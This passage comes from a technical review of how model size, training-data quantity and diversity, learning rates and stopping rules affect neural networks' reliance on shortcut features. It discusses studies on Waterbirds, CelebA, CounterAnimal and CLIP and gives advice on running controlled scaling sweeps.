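The finding that larger models copy random words more also needs careful interpretation. Adding a random word to the context reduced the right answer's average lead over the wrong one from 6.27 to 5.54 in the 111-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT model, and from 10.42 to 8.24 in the 13B model. The larger model's lead shrank more but remained larger, so a random word is probably less likely to change its answer. For false statements, the drop in the lead and the final lead agree on which model is less affected. The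 smallest model ended up favouring the false answer by 5.53, while the largest favoured the right one by 1.03.

### Three sizes with the same fine-tuning data

Tülu 3 lets researchers compare the shortcuts that models of different sizes learn in fine-tuning. Ai2 made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published the data. Supervised fine-tuning used the same set of about 940,000 examples at all three sizes, and Meta had pretrained all three models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the comparison is close to a fixed-data sweep.

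Murray and colleagues looked for accidental correlations in these examples. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from one set of coding problems, so the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code. To compare sizes, they used three other correlations:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian had short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" went with code that had no introduction.
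- Mathematics problems with a backstory about a character went with a particular solution format.

They added each feature to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared than with the original prompts.

All three models had learned the correlations to a significant degree. The 8B model was the most consistently affected, but Murray and colleagues saw no obvious pattern with size. This is reasonable evidence that a fiftyfold increase in size doesn't stop models from learning such correlations, but much weaker evidence that size has no effect, since a modest trend would be hard to detect with three models and three correlations.

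The 8B model's position may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the correlations. They used that model as their testbed, so they were more likely to notice correlations it had learned strongly. Later training stages could also hide a size trend that was present after supervised fine-tuning, if those stages had different effects at different sizes. In the 8B model, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some correlations and weakened others, with no pattern the researchers could predict.

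### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

The closest real-world counterpart to Waterbirds is CounterAnimal, a test set from *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). It covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on common backgrounds and 5,926 on uncommon ones. A model's score is its drop in accuracy from common to uncommon backgrounds, averaged over the 45 kinds. For example, one CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

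Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in models with larger backbones, the networks that process the image. For models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion image-caption pairs, the drop was 20.0 points with the ViT-B/16 backbone and 16.0, 12.6, 13.5 and 10.6 points with successively larger ones. Larger datasets did not consistently reduce the drop. The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust and that more data alone do not correct the bias.

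The evidence for the conclusion about size is fairly well controlled. All five LAION-2B models saw 32 or 34 billion examples, according to the checkpoint names that Wang and colleagues list, so the training data was nearly the same across sizes. However, the largest model used about twice the batch size of the others.

Their backbone labels don't always correspond to parameter count, however. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, but B/16 divides each image into four times as many patches and so needs roughly four times the compute. When both are trained on LAION-2B, B/16's drop is 4.2 points smaller than B/32's, about the same improvement as the step from B/16 to the much larger L/14. Part of that difference may arise because Wang and colleagues built the test from the animals and backgrounds on which a B/32 model trained on LAION-400M did badly.

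They left that backbone and that dataset out of their comparisons of scale for this reason. Without LAION-400M, the remaining datasets differ in source and filtering as well as quantity. With the B/16 backbone, the drop was 16.5 points for OpenAI's 400 million pairs, 20.0 for LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs, and 14.4 for DFN-2B, a heavily filtered collection of similar size to LAION-2B. The comparison therefore doesn't show the effect of adding more data of the same kind. The closest test of that is LAION-400M against LAION-2B, where the drop is only 0.9 points smaller with LAION-2B for B/16 and 1.6 points smaller for L/14, but this test includes the dataset used to select the photographs.

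Five datasets have results for both B/16 and L/14, so treating each dataset as a family gives a small worked example of family intercepts. The last two columns give the log-odds gap between common and uncommon backgrounds.

| Dataset | Drop, B/16 | Drop, L/14 | Change | Log-odds gap, B/16 | Log-odds gap, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 | −3.4 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI | 16.5 | 15.1 | −1.4 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
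| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 | −6.7 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 | −4.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 | −4.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The larger backbone lowers the drop in every dataset, by 3.9 points on average, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 6.3. Leaving out LAION-400M barely changes the average but widens the interval to between 0.6 and 7.5, which shows how much depends on each family when there are so few. (The DataComp change may also include an effect of training length. The listed checkpoints saw 13 billion examples for B/16 and 32 billion for L/14, although the L/14 entry repeats the figures for LAION-2B and may be a copying error.)

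The size effect in these data depends on the measure. In log-odds, the average change is +0.01, so the apparent benefit of size disappears. The larger backbones recognise animals better on both kinds of background, and in log-odds they improve by about the same amount on each. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness.

*From What to How* (2025) has a similar ambiguity. It reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing true images of a class from misleading ones, such as images that share only a background or contain printed text. But the larger models were also better at distinguishing true images from images of unrelated classes, so some of the improvement may reflect better general recognition.

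The CounterAnimal gap may also come only partly from backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out of the photographs, placed them on plain grey backgrounds and retested a CLIP model with the L/14 backbone. The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have vanished if backgrounds were its only cause. The researchers conclude that the photographs with uncommon backgrounds may be about 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons, perhaps including the animal's pose or distance from the camera.

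Their procedure used the correct label to decide which object in each picture to keep, but a version that didn't use the label left nearly the same gap, 8.8 points. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the animal's outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence for the objection because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may be using it.

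If more than half of the gap comes from harder photographs, a larger model could narrow it by being better at hard photographs, without relying less on backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues tested only one backbone size with the backgrounds removed. Repeating their test on all five LAION-2B models would show whether the part of the gap that disappears when the backgrounds are removed gets smaller as the models get larger.

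## Varying model size while the training data stay fixed

The five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B come close to a fixed-data sweep. Researchers who train their own models can run a proper sweep and can also control the order of the examples, the learning rate and when training stops. These settings matter a great deal. Two Waterbirds studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size, mainly because they trained their models differently.

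### Running the sweep

A sound procedure looks like this:

1. Fix the training set, including its counterexamples and any extra weight that some examples get.
2. Draw several random orders of the examples and use each order at every size.
3. Choose at least five sizes, from models too small to fit every training example to models that fit them all easily. Change width or depth, but not both at once.
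4. Write down a stopping rule before training starts, and save each model at regular intervals so that other rules can be compared later.
5. Tune the learning rate at each size, by a rule that doesn't use the diagnostic set.
6. Train each size several times from different random starting weights. If the runs share one pretrained network, say so.
7. For each size, report training accuracy as well as accuracy on both halves of the diagnostic set.

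The second step is there because small models can be more sensitive to the order of the data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple image classifiers of different widths. Some trained first on randomly labeled images and others on the real task, then all went through the same long second phase, mostly on the real task. Starting with random labels did lasting harm to the narrow networks' performance, while the widest networks ended up nearly as good either way. An ordinary shuffle is a far milder change, but a researcher who trains every model size on a single data order could still mistake an advantage that depends on that order for a general effect of size.

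Width and depth need to be considered separately because parameter count alone doesn't determine how well a model does. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), a language model with 24 layers of width 512 had a loss of 3.468, while one with 2 layers of width 1,024 had a loss of 3.542, though both had about 128 million parameters and trained on 6.4 billion tokens. At width 512, going from 16 to 24 layers raised the loss slightly, from 3.435 to 3.468.

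The sweep estimates b, the effect of size with data fixed, at only one amount of data. Compute still rises with size, and the amount of data per parameter falls. With the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, a model with 1,000 trained weights has nearly five images per weight, while one with 10 million has about 2,000 weights per image and can probably memorise the whole set. The measured effect of size therefore includes any effect of memorisation. A researcher has to repeat the sweep with several amounts of data to see whether size has the same effect when data are plentiful.

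"Fixed data" can mean the same number of examples seen or only the same dataset. If every model trains for the same number of passes over the dataset, all of them see the same number of examples, but some may be undertrained. If every model trains until it converges, only the dataset is the same, because models of different sizes may need different numbers of passes.

### Size when the counterexamples get extra weight

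Sagawa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender works as a shortcut because few of the men are blond. For Waterbirds, they kept one pretrained network fixed, passed its image features through a layer of random weights, and trained only a logistic regression on the result. Model size in that experiment is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000.

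They weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all four groups counted equally. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counted about 19 times as much as a waterbird on water.

On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the network of width 1 to over 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features, and no model with zero training error did better than 42.4%. Average error fell as size increased on both tasks, so choosing a model by average error, as is usual, would have favoured the larger ones.

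Their explanation is based on memorisation. A model that relies on the background gets the counterexamples wrong, and the extra weight on those examples makes the mistakes add heavily to the loss. A small model can't memorise the counterexamples one by one, so to reduce the loss it has to use a cue that works in every group, namely the bird. A large model can keep relying on the background and fit each counterexample separately, using details unique to that photograph.

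Once a large model has fitted the whole training set, its loss on the counterexamples is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 19 has little effect. Many different settings of the parameters fit the training set perfectly, and training tends to find one that memorises as little as possible. When the counterexamples are rare, that means keeping the shortcut and memorising them. The model has not memorised a new photograph of a waterbird on land, so it classifies the bird by the background. Consistent with this, the large models made no mistakes on the rare groups in training but many in testing.

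### The two properties of the data that reverse the effect

Sagawa and colleagues then built an artificial dataset to find out when this happens. It has 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy readings of the real cue and 100 of the shortcut. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the examples (the majority fraction), and its readings have a noise variance of 1, compared with 100 for the real cue. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

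By a rough count, a model that relies on the real cue has to memorise 476 of the 3,000 examples, because the cue points the wrong way in about 16% of them even after averaging 100 readings. A model that relies on the shortcut only has to memorise the 300 counterexamples, because the averaged shortcut is almost free of noise. The table repeats the count for two other settings.

| Majority fraction | Noise variance of the shortcut | Memorised when using the shortcut | Memorised when using the real cue | Effect of size on the worst group |
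|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 300 | 476 | Harmful |
| 50% | 1 | 1,500 | 476 | Helpful |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 1,200 | 476 | Helpful |

The last column follows the simulation, in which larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced, and did worse only when the shortcut was about as clean as the real cue or cleaner. The count is only a guide because a model can combine the two cues, but it explains why the same increase in size can help or harm depending on the data. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with pure noise, the harm disappeared and a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

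They also proved a version of the result for linear models. Under certain conditions, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model too small to memorise has one below one quarter. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every counterexample, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. The proof shows that the mechanism can produce the effect, but the evidence that it does so in the photographs comes from the pattern of errors.

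The account suggests discarding majority examples as a remedy, instead of giving the counterexamples more weight. The researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On these balanced sets, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set with weighting, and their average errors were almost the same. Sweeps on the full and balanced sets therefore give size effects with opposite signs, even though both are properly controlled.

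Regularisation changes the effect too. With a strong penalty on large weights, the big models could no longer fit every example, and their worst-group error fell. On Waterbirds, larger models then seemed to do better than small ones, but on CelebA a small model was still the best. (The CelebA comparison also changed the learning rate, from 0.01 with the weak penalty to 0.0001 with the strong one, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit.)

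### Ordinary training, from scratch and from pretrained weights

Weighting by group requires a shortcut label for every training example. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied training without such labels. They trained every model to convergence in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss. Their tasks were Waterbirds, two tasks from CelebA, and MNLI, where a negation in the second sentence is a shortcut for "contradiction". They varied width and depth separately in several kinds of network, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

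Increasing model size did not reduce worst-group performance in any of these settings. Among pretrained models, larger size steadily improved it on Waterbirds and MNLI and made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than the 18-layer one. Among models trained from scratch, size made almost no difference on any task.

Sagawa and colleagues had also tried ordinary training and found much the same, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. With ordinary training, their worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Weighting improved the small models a lot but the large ones hardly at all. In their main experiments, error therefore rose with size from an unusually low level in the small models to roughly the level that ordinary training produces at any size.

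| Study and task | Objective | Starting weights | Worst-group error as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, CelebA | Weighted | Random | Rises from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Sagawa, CelebA | Ordinary | Random | Stays above 50% |
| Sagawa, CelebA | Ordinary, balanced subset | Random | Falls |
| Sagawa, Waterbirds | Weighted | One fixed pretrained network | Rises from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| Pham, Waterbirds and CelebA | Ordinary | Random | Flat |
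| Pham, Waterbirds and MNLI | Ordinary | Pretrained at each size | Falls |
| Pham, CelebA | Ordinary | Pretrained at each size | Flat |

The flat results for networks trained from scratch are weak evidence that size is harmless, because a larger network has little room to get worse if even the smallest follows the shortcut nearly all the time. In these two studies, networks trained from scratch improved with size only when the training set was balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Neither study provides evidence that size alone, without pretraining or balanced data, reduces a network's reliance on a shortcut.

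Pretraining explains the remaining difference on Waterbirds, where both studies used pretrained networks. Sagawa and colleagues took the image features from a single ResNet-18 and added size afterwards, so their larger models could memorise more but had no better information about the bird. Pham and colleagues' larger pretrained networks were already larger during pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many bird species, so they probably learned better features for telling birds apart. The study held the data fixed both during and after pretraining, so this is still an effect of size, but much of it may come from pretraining.

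Other work also suggests that the starting weights matter. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour was a shortcut. Starting from random weights, the network depended on colour. The same network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, depended more on the animal. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise found that shortcut learning was worse in networks trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for ResNets of different depths trained from scratch, 20 times the rate for pretrained ones. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of pretraining, because high learning rates usually reduce shortcut reliance.

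*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) complicates the advice to use larger pretrained models by showing that the effect of size can depend on class balance. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and Pham and colleagues had not corrected for this. Balancing the classes requires no labels for the shortcut. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with balanced classes, size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing lowered worst-group error at every size but did not change the trend with size.

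They also fine-tuned newer image models and BERT models, ranging from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With the right kind of balancing, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. The worst cases were on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which models can use mentions of certain identities as a shortcut for predicting "toxic".

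### Learning rates that imitate a size effect

Larger models usually need lower learning rates. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) searched for the best rate at four sizes from 50 to 400 million parameters and found that it fell roughly as N^−0.31, where N is the parameter count, so a model ten times as large needs about half the rate. In other settings the shift is larger. According to *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), a rate that suits a network with 512 hidden units can make one with 2,048 learn very slowly or fail.

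The learning rate also affects shortcut reliance directly. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate and, in most experiments, trained until the network fitted every example. Higher rates reduced reliance on the shortcut across several datasets and network types, up to the point where training broke down.

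Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the shortcut first, and a high learning rate quickly makes them very confident in it. Standard training assigns a high loss to confident mistakes, so the counterexamples come to account for most of the loss, much as if they had been given extra weight. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples in a two-class task are counterexamples, and that the network follows the shortcut with a log-odds of 1, or about 73% confidence. The counterexamples then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the log-odds rise to 5, or 99.3% confidence, they contribute 95%.

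Any way of setting the learning rate can bias a comparison across model sizes. A single rate may suit one end of the size range better than the other, so that poor tuning looks like an effect of size. Tuning each size for average accuracy tends to give larger models lower rates, which could increase their reliance on the shortcut. The safest course is to train every size at several rates and report shortcut reliance for all of them. If the trend with size appears at every rate where the models train well, tuning is an unlikely explanation.

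Sagawa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for all their weakly regularised CelebA networks, so the learning rate may account for part of the trend there. It can't account for the trend on Waterbirds, where they used logistic regression on fixed features. That method has no learning rate to tune when a standard solver runs it to convergence, so the two results support each other.

Some methods are designed to let one learning rate work for every model size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) describes one that rescales the starting weights and learning rate of each part of the network as width and depth change. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best rate still changed when training ran for more steps with the same batch size, so models that stop at different times may need different rates even with such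 a method. These methods are also designed to achieve a low average loss, and a rate that is equally good for loss at two sizes may not be equally good at discouraging a shortcut.

### Stopping rules

Giving every model the same number of training steps can favour the larger ones. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers at one learning rate and found that depth mainly affected how fast they learned. The deeper models were ahead at any given step, so the measured gap depends on when training stops. The BERT models behaved similarly, and their gap in HEUR shrank with longer fine-tuning.

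Too little training can also make a model look incapable. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers to find which digits in a string determine its label. After 10,000 steps on 80,000 strings of length 18, accuracy was near chance in both testing (50.1%) and training (50.6%), so the model had not yet learned anything. With 100,000 steps, the same kind of model reached 100% on both. A model trained on 2,400 strings failed for a different reason. Its training accuracy was 99.3% and its test accuracy 53.7%, a sign of memorisation. Test accuracy alone would not distinguish the two failures, because it was low in both.

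In another comparison, Paren doubled the transformer's width and the number of training steps and used 30 times as much data, and the results got worse. This doesn't show that size does harm, because the larger model also made far fewer passes over each example.

Training to convergence also has a drawback, because worst-group accuracy can fall late in training. LaBonte and colleagues saw it collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they balanced the classes by weighting or repeating examples of the smaller class. They suspect that the models overfitted the few counterexamples in that class. Stopping training at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse, so the measured effect of model size could depend on whether training stops early or runs to convergence.

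The results also depend on which validation images are used to decide when to stop training. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treated overconfidence in the middle layers of two networks as a sign of shortcut learning. When the shortcut was uninformative in the validation images, this overconfidence was much weaker in DenseNet-121 than in ResNet-18. When the validation images kept the shortcut, it became much stronger in DenseNet-121 as well. The study suggests that DenseNet-121's larger capacity contributed to the difference between the networks. But DenseNet-121 is deeper and has fewer weights, about 8 million compared with nearly 12 million, so the difference is not an effect of parameter count.

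### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026), the most thorough recent sweep, found the opposite pattern to Sagawa and colleagues. It trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of a sequence of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Every model was trained from scratch on 16,384 sequences, with 30 runs per configuration. The table shows the percentage of runs that at some point got every counterexample in a test set right.

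| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | 1 layer, 1 attention head | 2 layers, 2 attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 43 |
| 90% | 0 | 77 |

The larger model did worse with balanced data and much better with a strong shortcut. By contrast, in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, increasing model size helped with balanced data and hurt with a strong shortcut.

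This may be because the real cue was noisy in the earlier simulation, so a model that used it still had to memorise hundreds of examples. In the number task, the sum determines the label exactly, so a model that learns to compute it has nothing to memorise, and the hard part is finding the rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong shortcut helps the model find it, because the model soon fits the majority and the remaining training signal comes mostly from counterexamples. At 90%, counterexamples produced about 9 times as much signal as the other examples in the one-layer model and 17 times as much in the two-layer model. The smaller model still relied on the shortcut, so a strong signal is evidently not enough, and the evidence for the mechanism is only correlational.

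The reversal did not appear in every version of the task, and on one of the four combinations of rule and shortcut, the models ranked in the opposite order. All models also used the same learning rate. The study's main strength is its repeated runs. With only three runs per configuration, about 30% of such studies would have found no successful runs for the one-layer model that succeeded a third of the time.

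Chou and Hoang use a generous definition of success, counting any run that solves the test set even briefly. When they increased the penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer runs still succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later went back to the shortcut. Counting only the runs that solved the test set at the end of training would lower the success rate from 70% to 20%.

Results on more realistic data are less dramatic. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. Larger networks were slightly better overall but not consistently better for the worst-off group, and optimiser settings mattered more than size. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on stories about what characters believe. Shortcuts in these stories hid the benefit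 of the larger model under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that extra capacity helps little when the shortcut works on the training data.

The clearest support for that idea comes from data with no counterexamples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks ignored the vehicle completely, and making them larger did not change this.

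## Varying data quantity and diversity while the model stays fixed

If a shortcut always works in training, making the network larger adds no training signal against using it. Changing the data might, but "more data" can mean new images of the same sort, images of a different sort, or more passes over the old ones. A researcher can vary these separately while keeping the network fixed.

### Four ways to change the data

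| Change | What it isolates | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on random subsets | Quantity, with the mixture unchanged | Training steps or passes (not both) |
| Swap one source for another | Composition, including diversity | Number of distinct examples, passes, and examples per class |
| Repeat the same data | Examples or tokens seen, with no new unique data | The dataset |
| Remove one kind of content | The effect of that content | Total size, by removing equally many random examples from a control set |

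Tu and colleagues used the control in the last row when they removed counterexamples from MNLI.

Researchers who train on random subsets must choose whether to fix the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data, even though this method looks like the simplest of the four. Suppose a researcher trains on Waterbirds for 100 passes, then discards half the images at random and trains again. Keeping the same number of steps means training on each remaining image 200 times instead of 100, while keeping 100 passes halves the number of steps.

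| Training set | Passes | Images seen | Distinct waterbirds on land | Times the network sees one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 480,000 | 56 | 5,600 |
| Half, same steps | 200 | 480,000 | 28 | 5,600 |
| Half, same passes | 100 | 240,000 | 28 | 2,800 |
| Full, half the steps | 50 | 240,000 | 56 | 2,800 |

The last two rows use the same amount of compute, so comparing them shows the effect of adding 28 counterexamples while training the network on each one half as often.

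The size of the discrepancy depends on c₁, the change in reliance from ten times as much unique data, and c₂, the change from ten times as many passes. A tenfold larger dataset changes reliance by c₁ if passes stay the same, and by c₁ − c₂ if steps stay the same, because the number of passes then falls tenfold. With the earlier values of c₁ = −4 and c₂ = −0.5, these slopes are close, at −4 and −3.5. But if repetition increases reliance, for example because the network memorises its few counterexamples, c₂ might be +1. The slope at fixed steps would then be −5, and a fifth of the apparent benefit of more data would come from less repetition.

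Chance also affects the makeup of small subsets. A random tenth of Waterbirds averages about 6 waterbirds on land, but one draw might contain 2 and another 10. A researcher should either draw several subsets of each size or sample each group separately, which keeps the share of counterexamples the same.

### Saying what diversity means

Diversity needs a stated measure, because a dataset can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. One simple measure is the effective number of backgrounds,

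1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of images with background i. Two equally common backgrounds give 2, and a single background gives 1. Take a version of Waterbirds with equally many waterbirds and landbirds, and the usual 95% on their typical backgrounds. Over the whole dataset, half the images show water and half show land, so the effective number is 2, the highest possible. Among waterbirds alone it is 1/(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.1. The backgrounds are as diverse as they can be, and the shortcut is as strong as ever. For a study of shortcuts, the useful figure is therefore diversity within each class.

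Even the number of distinct images can overstate how much variety a larger dataset adds. Half of LAION-400M is mostly near-copies of the rest, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed that half with little loss of accuracy. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 200 million images reached 62.1% on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for a model trained on the full collection, and 48.6% compared with 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings.

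The same researchers also measured how close training images are to a test set. They converted each image into a vector with a CLIP model and used the cosine of the angle between two vectors as the images' similarity. In ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP recognised 35% of the drawings whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in training. This measures coverage of one test set, so a dataset can score well on it without being diverse.

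Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the easiest 5,000 images, the hardest 5,000, or a random 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on the hardest images gave the highest effective robustness, but lower ordinary accuracy than training on the random selection. The researchers suggested that hard images may resemble those in the shifted test set or may be more diverse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers measured the images' difficulty but not their diversity or their resemblance to the shifted test set.

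### Random subsets of large image collections

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) dealt with the choice between steps and passes over the data by training a network for every combination of dataset size and training length. They pretrained a large ResNet on subsets of ImageNet-21K, from about 1 million images to all 13 million, for 112,000, 457,000 or 1.12 million steps. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet and tested it on shifted versions of the benchmark.

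Going from the smallest subset and shortest training to the full set and longest training cut the error by 20% to 30% on most of the tests. That comparison changes both data and training length, so the intermediate runs are more informative. For any given number of steps, more data always helped. But on every subset short of the full 13 million images, 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than 457,000, probably because the network overfitted. This harm from extra passes corresponds to a positive c₂. An experiment with only the longest schedule would therefore have overstated the value of new images.

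The harm from repetition was much weaker in a parallel series on JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Even on subsets of 1 or 5 million images, the longest training often gave the best accuracy. The harm from repetition therefore seems to depend on the source of the images.

Andreassen and colleagues took the JFT models, all with the same architecture, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They measured effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes. The peak during fine-tuning rose with the number of pretraining images up to 32 million, then levelled off. They suspect that the fixed number of pretraining steps caused the plateau. At a fixed number of steps, a network passes over 32 million images about nine times as often as over 300 million, so beyond 32 million the new images were only replacing repeats. The flat part of the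 curve suggests that, for training of this length, a new image was worth about as much as another look at an old one. It doesn't show that 32 million images are enough. (The five runs behind each point repeat the fine-tuning and not the pretraining, so one lucky or unlucky pretraining run could also bend the curve.)

Both studies measured general robustness rather than reliance on a specific shortcut. Djolonga and colleagues came closest to testing a shortcut when they pasted 614 cut-out objects onto nature photographs and varied the objects' position, size and rotation. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a network may learn to rely on finding it there. With more pretraining data, accuracy became more even across positions, especially in the larger of two networks. The researchers chose backgrounds without regard to the settings where each object usually appears, so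 the test can't show whether a familiar background helps.

### What made CLIP robust

Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible reasons for this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
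|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Earlier experiments with random subsets | Accuracy changed but effective robustness did not |
| Captions in training | Captions compared with class labels on the same images | Both followed roughly the same trend |
| Wording of prompts at test time | Over 100 combinations of templates and class names | Robustness rose only where accuracy fell |
| Contrastive loss, which rewards similar representations for matching pairs | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
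| Source of the images | YFCC, a collection from the photo site Flickr, in place of ImageNet | Consistently higher effective robustness |

The caption test is the best controlled. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one ResNet-50 to match these images with their captions and another to predict their class labels. Both were far less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained language encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

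They also tried to match CLIP's robustness without training on captions. They pretrained a network on the 14.8 million images of YFCC-15M alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Class labels found by a simple word search could therefore provide most of what the captions contributed.

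They conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause. The evidence that the distribution matters is stronger than the evidence that its diversity does, because they changed the source of the images without measuring how diverse either source was. YFCC's advantage could come from one kind of picture that ImageNet lacks.

The case against dataset size is also weaker than the rest. It relies on other researchers' finding that random subsets of a training set all follow the same trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy. But the JFT series shows that the amount of pretraining data can change effective robustness, at least partway through fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues reconcile the two findings by suggesting that quantity matters only when the extra data come from a different distribution than the fine-tuning task. Effective robustness also excludes any benefit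 a larger dataset brings by raising ordinary accuracy.

### Twenty times the data, from more sources

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, instead measured robustness as average accuracy on four shifted test sets, and found that data quantity had a large effect. They trained a ResNet-50 on increasing amounts of JANuS, a collection they assembled to cover 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on the shifted sets was .42 with about 120,000 images, .66 with about 1.2 million and .70 with 2.4 million. They reported that this last model was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images.

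However, the data sources changed along with the amount of data. The table gives the training data for each ResNet-50, with two networks trained on ordinary ImageNet data for comparison.

| Training data | Amount | Ordinary accuracy | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 1× | .870 | .424 |
| ImageNet-100 and OpenImages | 2× | .904 | .511 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION | 4× | .901 | .570 |
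| JANuS (all four sources) | 10× | .908 | .655 |
| JANuS and more YFCC | 20× | .927 | .702 |
| ImageNet-1k | 10× | .956 | .505 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 100× | .939 | .538 |

Between 2× and 10×, ordinary accuracy rose by 0.4 points while robustness rose by 14.4. This fits a change in the kind of images, since the two accuracies tend to rise and fall together across random subsets of a single source. The ImageNet rows also fit this explanation, because a hundred times the data, nearly all from ImageNet, gave less robustness than four times the data from two sources.

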